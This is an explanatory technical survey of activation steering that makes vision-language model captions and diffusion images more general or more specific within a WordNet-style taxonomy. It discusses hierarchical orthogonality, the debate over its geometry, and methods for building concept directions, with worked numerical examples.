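# Steering image captions and generated images toward more general or more specific categories

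## What does it mean to steer an output up or down a taxonomy?

A photograph of a poodle can carry the caption "a poodle", "a dog" or "an animal". All three are true, but each names a wider category than the last. A vision-language model, which relates images and text, uses one of these levels of generality whenever it describes a picture. Steering is a way to shift that level while the model runs, without retraining it. A researcher finds a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept such as "dog" and adds it to the model's internal numbers or subtracts it from them. Researchers hope the right vector would turn "poodle" into "dog", or "dog" into "poodle", and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

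### Levels and names

A taxonomy is a hierarchy of categories in which each lower category is a kind of the one above it. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) describes this relation as inclusion: everything in a category also belongs to the wider category, which has other members too. Every poodle is a dog, but not every dog is a poodle. So replacing a correct category name with a more general one above it keeps it correct, while replacing it with a more specific one below it may make it wrong.

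Whole captions can also be more or less general. *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015) treats a caption as an abstraction of its picture, so "woman walking her dog", "person walking" and "entity" can all be true of one photograph. Changing "woman" to "person" moves up a taxonomy. Leaving out the dog also makes the caption vaguer, but it doesn't change the level of any category. A measure of vagueness alone would not distinguish these two changes.

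Experimenters often take their hierarchy from WordNet, Princeton University's database of English. It groups words that share a meaning into sets and links each set to a more general set above it and more specific sets below it (Miller, 1995). The more general set is the parent, the more specific sets are the children, and sets with the same parent are siblings. HyperDic's *poodle* page, which draws on WordNet, gives "dog" as the parent and the toy, miniature, standard and large poodle as the children. In Cavar's (2017) printout of WordNet's children of "dog", the poodle's siblings include the corgi, the dalmatian and the pug.

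In this database, "one level up" has no fixed size and sometimes has more than one right answer. Vendrov and colleagues pointed out that "person" is one step below "organism" while "cat" is eight steps below it. According to the documentation of Wn, a Python library, one route from "dog" up to "animal" passes through "canine", "carnivore", "placental mammal" and eventually "chordate". People don't use "chordate" in photo captions. Miller wrote that a set usually has only one parent, but *Sample usage for wordnet*, from the Python language toolkit NLTK, shows that "dog" has two, "canine" and "domestic animal". Siblings also do not always exclude each other. For example, Cavar's list also contains "puppy" and "working dog", and a poodle can be either.

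People also have a favourite level, which Rosch and colleagues called the basic level. It is the widest category whose members still share many attributes and look roughly alike. "Chair" is basic, "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" is below. In one experiment, students named colour pictures of 54 objects, with ten students naming each picture. Some students got all the pictures in one packet, where only specific names would have distinguished every picture from the others. Even then, 530 of the 540 names were basic-level and 5 were more specific. Other students from the same pool knew most of the alternative names, so ignorance does not explain the result. The favourite level depends on the speaker, though. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts used more specific names as often as basic ones within their own field.

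Vision-language models also seem to favor basic-level words, though less strongly than people do. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) prompted two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B, to describe the main subject of 28,250 images in minimal words. The basic-level word appeared in 60% of Llama's answers and 52% of Molmo's. These figures fell to 54% and 49% when the prompt told the model to answer as an expert. The scoring only checked for matching words, so the other answers could be more specific, more general, synonyms or wrong.

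This habit makes some steering results ambiguous. If a vector changes "poodle" to "dog", the caption has moved up the taxonomy, but it has also moved toward the word most people would use anyway. A vector that only pushed toward ordinary words would give the same result. Changing "dog" to "animal" is a better test because it moves the caption away from the usual name.

### Where a vector can go in

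The evidence comes from three kinds of system. The simplest is CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 with many successors. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) uses this measure because it reflects CLIP's training objective. A researcher can add a vector to the embedding of the picture or of the caption. CLIP doesn't write sentences, so the added vector changes how given captions rank, such as whether the picture lies closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a poodle".

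Cosine similarity can't distinguish up from down in a taxonomy, because "poodle" is exactly as close to "dog" as "dog" is to "poodle". Vendrov and colleagues instead trained embeddings with a built-in order. These classified WordNet pairs as true or false ancestor pairs with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for a version that used cosine similarity. Chaining together the links already in the training data got 88.2%, so the gain from learning was modest. Even if a CLIP-type model holds information about levels, a single similarity score between two categories won't show which is the parent.

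A captioner such as LLaVA joins an image encoder to a language model. In LLaVA-Next 7B, which *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied, a CLIP encoder turns the picture into a series of image tokens, a small network converts these into the language model's format, and the language model writes the text. Researchers can intervene at several points. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) changed the image tokens before they entered the language model, and only those that covered the relevant object. *Line of Sight* edited the residual stream inside the language model, the running vector at each token position that the layers read from and add to. These edits had more effect in the earlier layers. Setting the residual stream to zero at all the image tokens after layer 12 left the descriptions about as coherent as before, which suggests that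 the image information has already passed to the text positions by then. A vector added to the image tokens after that point is probably too late to affect the text.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by an embedding of the prompt that often comes from CLIP's text encoder. The steering vector can be added to the prompt's embedding or to the activations (the intermediate numbers) of the denoising network, at every step or only at some. Timing may matter here too. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) argues that these models implicitly hold a hierarchy of concepts, with a basic level at an intermediate amount of noise, where the class of thing in the picture becomes fixed. If that is right, a vector added later might still change a dog's coat but would be unlikely to turn the dog into a cat.

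The edit has the same form in all three systems:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the vector the model computes at the chosen place, such as an embedding or the residual stream at one token position and layer. The concept direction v has as many entries as h. The steering strength α is a number, positive to add the concept and negative to subtract it. The result, h′, replaces h in the rest of the model's computation. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) applied this equation to six recent models in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They computed v as the average difference in h across 100 pairs of images, each with one image that contains the concept and one that doesn't.

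Values of α from different studies are not comparable. Deng and colleagues define α = 1 as the average difference between images with the concept and images without it. De Senneville and colleagues rescale the vector first, so that α = 1 is a push equal in length to the object's average image token. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), which steers captions of ambiguous pictures, uses values of α up to 16.

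A little algebra shows what to ask of v. Suppose the presence of a concept c shows up as the inner product of h with some vector w (multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products). After the edit the reading becomes

w · h′ = w · h + α(w · v)

so the edit shifts the reading for c by α(w · v), and leaves it alone only if v is at right angles to w. To get from "poodle" to "dog", the poodle reading should fall while the readings for dog, animal, white and sofa stay where they were. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a parallel case from text-only models: steering between "bird" and "fish" should change the kind of animal but not the probability that it is an animal. This needs a geometry in which whatever marks out a child lies at right angles to its parent's vector, a condition that *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit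 for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) calls hierarchical orthogonality. The algebra is also only a first approximation for captioners and image generators, because the layers after the edit are not linear.

### Clean edits and failed ones

A clean upward edit changes the caption "a white poodle on a red sofa" to "a white dog on a red sofa", which is still true and loses only the breed.

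Pictures are harder to steer up the taxonomy, since any picture of a dog shows a particular dog. Rosch and colleagues found that the basic level is the most general one at which people can form a concrete image of a category as a whole, so a picture of "an animal in general" may not be a sensible target. An image generator's output can move up only across many pictures, so after the edit, the prompt "a poodle" should produce dogs of various breeds.

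A clean downward edit adds correct detail, as in "a white toy poodle on a red sofa". A fixed vector looks risky here because it stays the same whatever the photograph shows. A push toward "toy poodle" may well produce those words for a large poodle too. A direction for "more specific" that lets the model choose the subcategory would be more useful, but it would depend on the model's ability to recognise the right one. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), every model tested on images of birds and other species, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, became less accurate as the categories got finer.

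Still, it may be possible to move an output somewhat further down the taxonomy without adding errors. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) notes that multimodal models tend to answer too generically, and examines whether they can get closer to the best of 64 sampled answers without making more mistakes. It uses further training, so whether an added vector could do the same remains an open question. For image generators, the risk of a false output mostly disappears because there is no photograph to contradict, only a prompt.

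Edits fail in three main ways. One is a sideways move from the category to a sibling. For example, "a white corgi on a red sofa" is at the same level of the taxonomy as the original caption, but it is false. This failure is easy to miss. *CFM* (2026) reports an experiment that steered captions away from each object category in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and counted a success whenever the new caption didn't mention the category. Changing "dog" to "animal", changing it to "cat" and leaving it out would all count equally as successes.

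Another failure is leakage, a change in something the edit should not touch, such as the colour of the coat or the sofa. De Senneville and colleagues steered attributes of an object, such as whether it looked blurry, and checked whether the model's name for the object also changed. At strengths where each method hit its target 40% of the time, the name changed 19.7% of the time with directions built from class averages and 4.7% of the time with their own method. Category steering needs the reverse check, whether attributes change when the name does, but the large gap between methods suggests that some leakage comes from a badly chosen vector and not from the model.

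The remaining failure is loss of fluency, where the text or picture becomes less coherent, typically because α is too large. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* guards against this by requiring a steered caption to have at most 1.2 times the perplexity of an unsteered one. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. The same experiments showed several failures together on drawings that can look like either a young or an old woman. No steering strength produced a caption that specified "young" or "old". The words about hair, hat and lighting changed instead, and fluency declined before the target changed.

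### How much of the evidence is direct

As of December 2026, there seems to be no large study that steers a multimodal model up and down a taxonomy and scores the output at every level. The closest is probably *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains two sparse autoencoders together. One is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, and the other gathers those features into groups, so that "truck" and "jeep" can both fall under "vehicle". *SAE++* reports that steering with a whole group changes the model's output. That comes close to steering with a parent category, but the groups come from what the network learned, not from a taxonomy. Another example in the paper puts "barrel" and "drum" under "cylinder", which looks more like a similarity of shape than a step up to a parent category.

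Other projects control the level of specificity without adding a concept direction. *TaxaDiffusion* (2025) retrains the part of Stable Diffusion that takes in the prompt, one rank at a time from class down to species. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) feeds taxonomy embeddings into an image generator alongside the text. In *Steerable Visual Representations* (2026), a more detailed text prompt yields finer visual features. These results are good evidence that models can use level information when someone supplies it, but weaker evidence that this information already lies along a direction one could add or subtract.

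Most ordinary steering experiments do not test moves up or down a taxonomy. Rajaram and colleagues drew 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, so their edits mostly go across it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) covers emotion, age, size, colour and position, among others, and none of these is a step from a category to its parent. Deng and colleagues found that, at the best layer, steering succeeded about 25% of the time on average for "abstract concepts", against 59% for physical objects. Their abstract concepts are things like justice and danger, so the lower figure is not evidence that "animal" is harder to reach than "poodle".

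## Are general and specific concepts stored separately enough to edit one alone?

An edit can remove "poodle" and keep "dog" only if the vector for "poodle" splits into two perpendicular parts, one common to all dogs and one specific to the breed. The most detailed argument for this structure concerns text-only language models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived the right angle from a definition of what a category vector should do, then looked for it in Gemma-2B.

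### How a category gets a vector

Their account covers only the last step of a language model. At that step, the model represents the text so far as a vector h and each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a vector g. The inner product h · g is the token's logit, a score that a standard formula converts into the probability that the token comes next. If a researcher adds a vector v to h, each token's logit changes by v · g, whatever the text was, so inner products fully determine the effect of an edit at this step.

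Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of tokens. "Mammal" is the set containing tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and it lies below "animal" because all its tokens are also animal tokens. Adding the vector for "animal" must make the output more likely to be about an animal. It must not affect anything that can vary independently, such as whether the output is in French, or make one kind of animal more likely relative to another. A vector that also raised the probability of mammals relative to birds would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

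It follows that every animal token has the same inner product with the animal vector, since otherwise the vector would favour some animals over others. "Cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, all other tokens have an inner product of zero. Park and colleagues use this constant to fix the vector's length. If p is the vector of a parent category, then

p · g = p · p for every member token g

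so the member tokens all lie on a flat surface that meets the tip of p at right angles. Their theorem extends this from tokens to the vectors of subcategories. For a child c of p,

p · (c − p) = 0

which is hierarchical orthogonality. By the same theorem, p is at right angles to the difference between any two of its children, and the step from "mammal" to "dog" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

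Angles depend on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues put the context vectors and the token vectors into one common space by whitening, which centres the token vectors on their average and rescales them until they vary equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the model's original vector for token y, E[γ] is the average over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread. Rescaling the context vectors in the opposite way keeps the model's probabilities unchanged. The inner product in this space, called the causal inner product, is meant to put at right angles any concepts that can change independently, such as a word's language and its gender.

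### What the right angle would allow

A two-dimensional example shows why this would help. Let "dog" be (3, 0) and "poodle" be (3, 2), so that the child-minus-parent direction is (0, 2). The dog reading, which is the inner product with (3, 0), is 9 for both. Subtracting (0, 2) from "poodle" gives (3, 0), which removes the breed but keeps the dog reading at 9. Subtracting the whole poodle vector gives (0, 0), and the dog reading falls to 0. Changing the breed also preserves the dog reading. If "corgi" is (3, −1), moving from "poodle" to "corgi" adds (0, −3), and the reading stays at 9.

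To move up several levels, a researcher could subtract the child-minus-parent direction for each level in turn. The vector for "poodle" equals the vector for "animal" plus all the child-minus-parent directions between them, because the intermediate terms cancel. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* bases an image classifier on this sum. It also calculates that an ideal hierarchy of this kind, with L levels and b children per category, needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. Using the paper's figures for WordNet, 14 levels and at most 25 children per category, the minimum is 38. CLIP embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a lack of dimensions is not the obstacle.

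Adding the vector for the parent category "dog" raises "poodle" and "corgi" by the same amount, because the vector represents membership in the category and not a level of generality. It therefore won't change the caption "poodle" to "dog" while the breed component is still there. Because the breed component is at a right angle to the dog vector, removing it leaves the output about a dog, but whether the model then writes "dog" or names a breed depends on other influences, such as its tendency to use basic-level words.

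Hierarchical orthogonality also depends on vector length. The equation p · c = p · p can hold only if the child's vector is longer than the parent's, but cosine similarity ignores length, and researchers often scale CLIP embeddings to length 1. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, p · (c − p) equals cos θ − 1, which is negative unless the vectors are identical. Exact hierarchical orthogonality is then impossible, and adding the child-minus-parent direction would lower the parent's reading somewhat. Park and colleagues also note that their theorem needs vectors with a definite length, not just a direction.

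### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 957 WordNet categories, 593 of nouns and 364 of verbs. They kept a category only if at least 50 of its words, counting plurals, tenses and capitalised forms, were in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector along which the member words have nearly equal projections, well away from those of the rest of the vocabulary. This method favours the predicted pattern, so held-out words provide a fairer test. They fitted the vectors on 70% of each category's words and checked the other 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members averaged close to 1 and other words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0.

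Across the noun hierarchy, a parent's vector was also nearly perpendicular to its child-minus-parent directions, with cosines close to 0. Results were similar for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

They also calculated the effect of edits. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the balance between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. Adding the direction from "scientist" to "contestant" raised the logits of contestant words relative to scientist words by 14.42 and changed the balance between "athlete" and "player", both subcategories of "contestant", by −0.15.

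The edits had little unintended effect on average, but the effect varied across word pairs. For mammals and reptiles, the average shift was −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22 across pairs. A shift of 1.22 multiplies or divides the odds between two words by about 3.4. That is small compared with the intended shift of 5.13, which multiplies the odds by about 170, but it could still change which animal the model names when two are close in probability.

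Three limits matter for image captions. The whitening method works only at the last layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of earlier layers an open question. It also handles only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that this excludes cases such as Babe Ruth as a kind of baseball player, and studies such hierarchies across the intermediate layers. Finally, the 50-word minimum restricts the test to fairly broad categories such as "animal" and "mammal". "Poodle" has only a handful of words and would not qualify, so the evidence is thinnest for specific categories, where most of the examples in this field begin.

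### Would random categories look the same?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the result is close to automatic. They found the same right angles for random concepts and for opposites, and got similar results from random data. They attribute this to whitening, which they say makes almost everything in a high-dimensional space almost orthogonal. Chance alone does produce near-right angles in such a space. For two random vectors with 2,048 entries, the length of Gemma-2B's vectors, the cosine typically differs from zero by about 0.02.

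But this explanation gives the wrong cosine. If p and c are unrelated and at right angles, p · (c − p) is −p · p, not zero. For vectors of equal length, the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71. It is near 0 only if the child's vector contains the parent's in full, which random vectors don't do. Park and colleagues checked this by replacing each true parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0.

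The example of opposites also looks weak. Park replied to the critics that their plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, "sadness" had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference between sadness and joy, far from the 0 of a right angle.

The random categories are a better objection. In Park's example, the child is {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent is {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the parent's vector p and the child's vector c are the averages of their words' vectors. Then p · p is 1/6. The three shared words each add 1/6 × 1/3 to p · c, so it is also 1/6. That makes p · (c − p) exactly zero, which means p and c − p are at right angles even though the categories are meaningless. This happens because the same words went into both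 averages. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator than an average, but the right angle still remained when they shuffled the token vectors.

They responded by sampling 70% of the words for each category separately, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's. With shuffled vectors, the right angle disappeared and the cosine fell to about −0.2. The plain-average model gives a similar figure, −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as its child. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near 0, as expected if the words of a category share a common component, because any large sample of them would then give roughly the same vector.

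This control seems to me to answer the critics' main objection, though they were right that a right angle alone proves little. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the comparisons with random parents and shuffled vectors appeared only in the second version of the paper.

### Word statistics as a source of the geometry

Even if the right angle is real, the model may not have developed it to handle categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* derives much of the pattern from how often words appear near each other. Words close together in WordNet's taxonomy co-occur more often, so "tree" appears with "plant" more than with "organism". Word2vec, an older and much simpler method, builds word vectors from such counts. If co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in the taxonomy, the main directions of variation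 among the vectors must separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small taxonomy of organisms, an early direction separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The paper confirms this order in word2vec and also finds it in Gemma-2B's token vectors.

The derivation supports sideways edits, such as changing "bird" to "fish", better than edits up or down the hierarchy. In its idealised form, the inner product of two words' vectors depends only on the number of links between the words. "Animal" is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so its vector is at right angles to the difference between theirs, and moving from one to the other leaves the "animal" component unchanged. Moving between a parent and its child does change the parent component. A word is closer to itself than to its child, so p · (c − p) is negative, where p and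 c are the parent and child vectors. The paper's fitted curve puts the cosine between p and c − p at about −0.60.

This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, who build each category's vector from all the words in the category, not from its name. But it suggests that researchers have less reason to expect a clean result from subtracting the vector for the word "dog" from the vector for "poodle".

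### The same pattern in image encoders

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this geometry in 25 image encoders and 19 language models. The image encoders included CLIP and models such as MAE, which learns by reconstructing pixels. Each concept was a class in ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled images, and its vector was the average over the class's members. Each concept's parents and siblings came from WordNet.

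After whitening, the average cosine was about 0.72 between a child and its parent, about 0 between the parent and the child-minus-parent direction, and about −0.30 between the child-minus-parent directions of two siblings. The pattern held at every layer, not just at the last step, which Park and colleagues studied. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* also reports empirical evidence for hierarchical orthogonality in vision-language models.

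Shang and colleagues also replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept. The cosine between that concept and the child-minus-concept direction was −0.71, the value expected when the child and the concept are unrelated vectors of equal length. High dimensionality therefore doesn't explain the cosine of zero for true parents, though averaging still could.

Suppose a parent's vector p is the mean of its k children's vectors, and write dᵢ = cᵢ − p for each child-minus-parent direction. These differences add up to zero, because that is what subtracting a mean does. Their inner products with p must then add up to zero as well:

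p · d₁ + p · d₂ + … + p · dₖ = 0

So the average is zero for any set of vectors, including meaningless ones, and whitening doesn't change this. The siblings follow a similar rule. The squared length of d₁ + … + dₖ is also zero, and if all the differences have the same length r, expanding the square gives

k r² + k(k − 1) r² m = 0

where m is the mean cosine between two different siblings' directions. Hence m = −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. The measured −0.30 falls between them.

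| Cosine | True parent, Shang and colleagues | Unrelated concept, Shang and colleagues | Mean of four unrelated vectors, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with reference | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Child minus reference, with reference | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Child minus reference, with sibling minus reference | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.33 |

The last column assumes four vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, with their mean as the reference. These vectors carry no meaning, yet they reproduce the zero and come close to the −0.30. They explain the 0.72 less well. With four children, a value of 0.72 requires siblings to have a cosine of about 0.36 with each other, so the encoders seem to place related categories together.

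How much of the pattern comes from averaging depends on how Shang and colleagues formed the parents. They describe each class as a "centroid over its members", which could mean two things. If the members of "dog" include the photographs of every breed, the parent is a weighted mean of its children and the calculation applies almost directly. If "dog" has its own separate photographs, the remedy that worked for Park and colleagues, the effect of averaging is smaller but probably remains. Every photograph of a dog shows some particular dog, so the average over many of them should still lie near a weighted average of the breeds.

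Even if the inner products between parents and child-minus-parent directions average zero, editing what is specific to one child can still change how strongly it expresses the parent concept. Suppose a parent is (2, 0) and its two children are (3, 1) and (1, −1). The parent is the mean of the children, and its inner products with the two child-minus-parent directions are 2 and −2. Subtracting the first direction from the first child lowers that child's inner product with the parent from 6 to 4, while subtracting the second direction from the second child raises its inner product from 2 to 4. For steering, the spread across individual pairs therefore matters more than the mean. Shang and colleagues plotted this distribution for four models. It was symmetric around zero, and slightly narrower for the two image encoders than for the two language models.

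### From angles to the effect of an edit

At the last layer of a language model, a right angle in the whitened space translates directly into an effect on the output. The link is less direct elsewhere. In a captioner, for example, the nonlinear layers after the edit may not identify "dog" by the direction that a researcher estimated from averages. Word2vec has this geometry even though no later computation uses it.

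The measurements also may not carry over to an actual edit because they depend on the choice of coordinates. Shang and colleagues whiten the representations because a few directions with a large spread can dominate every cosine in the original space. In one constructed example, a representation had lost one of two concepts entirely, yet a model that added the two together explained 99% of the variance before whitening and 56% after. But CLIP ranks captions by cosine similarity in its original coordinates, where directions that are at right angles in the whitened space generally no longer are. A researcher who subtracts raw averages therefore can't rely on the whitened result.

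A category direction from a text-only model may also carry over only partly to an image encoder. Shang and colleagues rotated the spaces of different models onto each other and compared the differences between concepts, such as "dog" minus "cat". The average cosine was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two image encoders and 0.49, still well above chance, between a language model and an image encoder.

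Hierarchical orthogonality protects only the parent category. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* gives "polar bear" minus "bear" as an example of a child-minus-parent direction, and suggests that it represents features such as white fur. Subtracting this direction from the embedding of a polar bear photo could leave the "bear" component unchanged but still make the caption omit the accurate detail that the bear is white.

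## How is an upward or downward direction built and applied?

A researcher finds a concept direction by comparing examples that differ in the concept. Any other difference between the examples also ends up in the direction, so subtracting "bear" from "polar bear" gives a direction that includes white fur. The examples can be photographs or words, and the researcher can train a classifier instead of subtracting, but each choice adds different unwanted features to the direction.

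### Averages over photographs

The simplest method subtracts one average from another and needs only labelled photographs. Rajaram and colleagues passed photographs of two ImageNet classes through LLaVA-Next and averaged the residual stream at one layer, first over each photograph's image tokens and then over the photographs in each class. To steer from one class to the other, they subtracted the first class's average from the second's and added the result at every image token.

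*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* presents DACO, a method for steering models away from harmful answers. Many WordNet categories have no ready collection of photographs, so DACO uses CLIP to rank captioned pictures by how well they match each WordNet noun. It takes the 50 best matches as positive examples and picks 50 negative examples at random from the worst-matching quarter, because the very worst matches were sometimes blank or blurred. The concept direction is the model's average activation on the positives minus its average on the negatives.

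The negative examples determine which category level the direction represents. Pictures that match "poodle" badly will mostly show no dog at all, so a "poodle" direction that uses them as negatives should contain "dog" and "animal" as well as the breed. Subtracting it would remove all three. To move up only one level, a researcher has to compare poodles with dogs in general, which gives the child-minus-parent direction.

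The photographs of dogs in general may include poodles, but this only makes the direction shorter. Let c be the poodle average, o the average over all other dogs, and f the share of poodles among the dog photographs. The dog average is then p = f c + (1 − f) o, and

c − p = (1 − f)(c − o)

The direction from "poodle" up to "dog" is the same as the direction from poodles to the average of all other breeds. Too strong a push along it goes past the average dog, toward dogs that look least like poodles.

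A direction built from photographs also picks up whatever tends to appear alongside the concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from celebrity portraits. Neckties and moustaches both appear mostly on men, so adding the "necktie" direction to a portrait can add a moustache too. The directions in that paper were fitted by regression. For a yes-or-no label, regression gives a multiple of the difference between the two groups' averages, so subtracting one average from the other has the same problem.

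Another problem arises when researchers sort the examples by the model's own output. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, typically collect activations for images whose generated caption contains a chosen word, such as "dog". If a researcher compared images captioned "poodle" with images captioned "dog", the direction might reflect the choice of word more than the breed. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in text-only models. A vector meant to capture correct reasoning about contradictions instead captured a preference for the label "contradiction", because the models succeeded on these items almost only when they gave that answer.

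Paired examples avoid some of this. Khayatan and colleagues also ran the same images through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations. Because the images are identical, their backgrounds cancel out, but any side effects of the fine-tuning remain in the average.

### One edit in four coordinates

Suppose a model represents an image with four numbers. The first two measure how strongly the image shows an animal and a dog. The third measures how much more it resembles a poodle than the average dog does, and the fourth is positive for indoor scenes and negative for outdoor ones. The average dog photograph is (4, 3, 0, 0). The average poodle photograph is (4, 3, 2, 1), because most of the poodles in this example were photographed indoors. The child-minus-parent direction is therefore (0, 0, 2, 1). The edit should turn an image of a poodle outdoors, (4, 3, 2,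 −1), into one of a dog outdoors, (4, 3, 0, −1).

| Edit | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract poodle minus dog | (4, 3, 0, −2) | A dog, but further outdoors than before |
| Subtract the whole poodle average | (0, 0, 0, −2) | An outdoor scene with no animal |
| Add the dog average | (8, 6, 2, −1) | A poodle, with the breed a smaller part of the whole |
| Subtract poodle minus dog at double strength | (4, 3, −2, −3) | A dog of some other breed, far outdoors |

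The first edit reaches the right category level but also changes the scene, because hierarchical orthogonality only guarantees that the reading for "dog" stays the same. A caption might then mention a garden that isn't in the image.

Adding the dog average leaves the breed coordinate at 2. In a CLIP-type model this might still move the image toward the general category, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. If the captions "a dog" and "a poodle" had the two averages as their embeddings, the image would be closer to "a poodle" before the addition (cosine similarity 0.93, against 0.91 for "a dog") and closer to "a dog" after it (0.98 against 0.94). But the scene's share of the vector shrinks in the same proportion as the breed's, and the later layers of a captioner could still use the breed coordinate.

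The right steering strength also depends on the image. A photograph with a breed coordinate of 3 would need a strength of 1.5, and a photograph of a corgi with a coordinate of −1 would need a push in the opposite direction. A researcher can avoid this by removing however much of the direction the image contains, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. DACO does this for its undesirable concepts. It intervenes in five neighbouring layers while the model generates its first 50 tokens, whereas Rajaram and colleagues changed the image tokens at a single layer.

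### Words instead of photographs

A researcher can also embed the phrases "a poodle" and "a dog" and subtract one embedding from the other. This uses no photographs, so the resulting direction can't reflect their backgrounds. CLIP embeds texts and images in the same space, so the researcher can add the difference directly to an image embedding.

Word embeddings contain associations from their training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) repeats a well-known example in which "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "homemaker". The difference between "poodle" and "dog" might likewise include associations with grooming or dog shows. Words can also be ambiguous. DACO identifies each WordNet category by its first listed name and removes duplicates, so the bird and the machine called "crane" would probably share one vector.

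The evidence for steering captioners with directions made from words is weak. In LLaVA-Next, Rajaram and colleagues tried the vectors the model uses to score each class name as the next word, and also the residual stream as the model processed the class name. Neither steered better than random vectors, while directions from photographs did far better. Using text-only examples hurt DACO less. Its score fell from 0.903 to 0.848 on a test of resistance to harmful requests and from 0.521 to 0.490 on a multi-subject exam. The difference may be because DACO works at middle to late layers, and Rajaram and colleagues found that image and text representations become more alike in deeper layers.

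### The weights of a classifier

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weight vector can be used as a concept direction, and training the probe requires the same labelled examples as averaging. But training chooses weights that separate the classes, and it can give nonzero weights to entries on which the classes don't differ.

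Suppose sharp photographs raise both the dog reading and the poodle reading. A probe for poodles can then do better by subtracting part of the dog reading, which cancels some of the effect of sharpness. A standard formula for such a probe, the Fisher discriminant, gives the weights up to scale as

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class. In the four-coordinate example, let each coordinate have variance 1, and let the dog and poodle coordinates have a covariance of 0.5 and the others none. The formula then turns (0, 0, 2, 1) into (0, −1, 2, 0.75). Subtracting this from the outdoor poodle gives (4, 4, 0, −1.75). The dog reading has risen for no good reason, and most of the shift in scene is still there.

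In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between this kind of probe and the plain difference of averages. They ran text-only experiments on three models and compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of averages than the best probes were, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the plain difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

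The choice of method probably matters more for a parent and child category, such as dog and poodle, than for unrelated categories, because the parent and child overlap heavily. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared classifier weights with differences of averages in text-only models. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 for compassion in Llama but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples were harder to separate. The paper suggests that a classifier may be preferable when examples are hard to separate, while Sadeghi and Becker's results favour something closer to averages.

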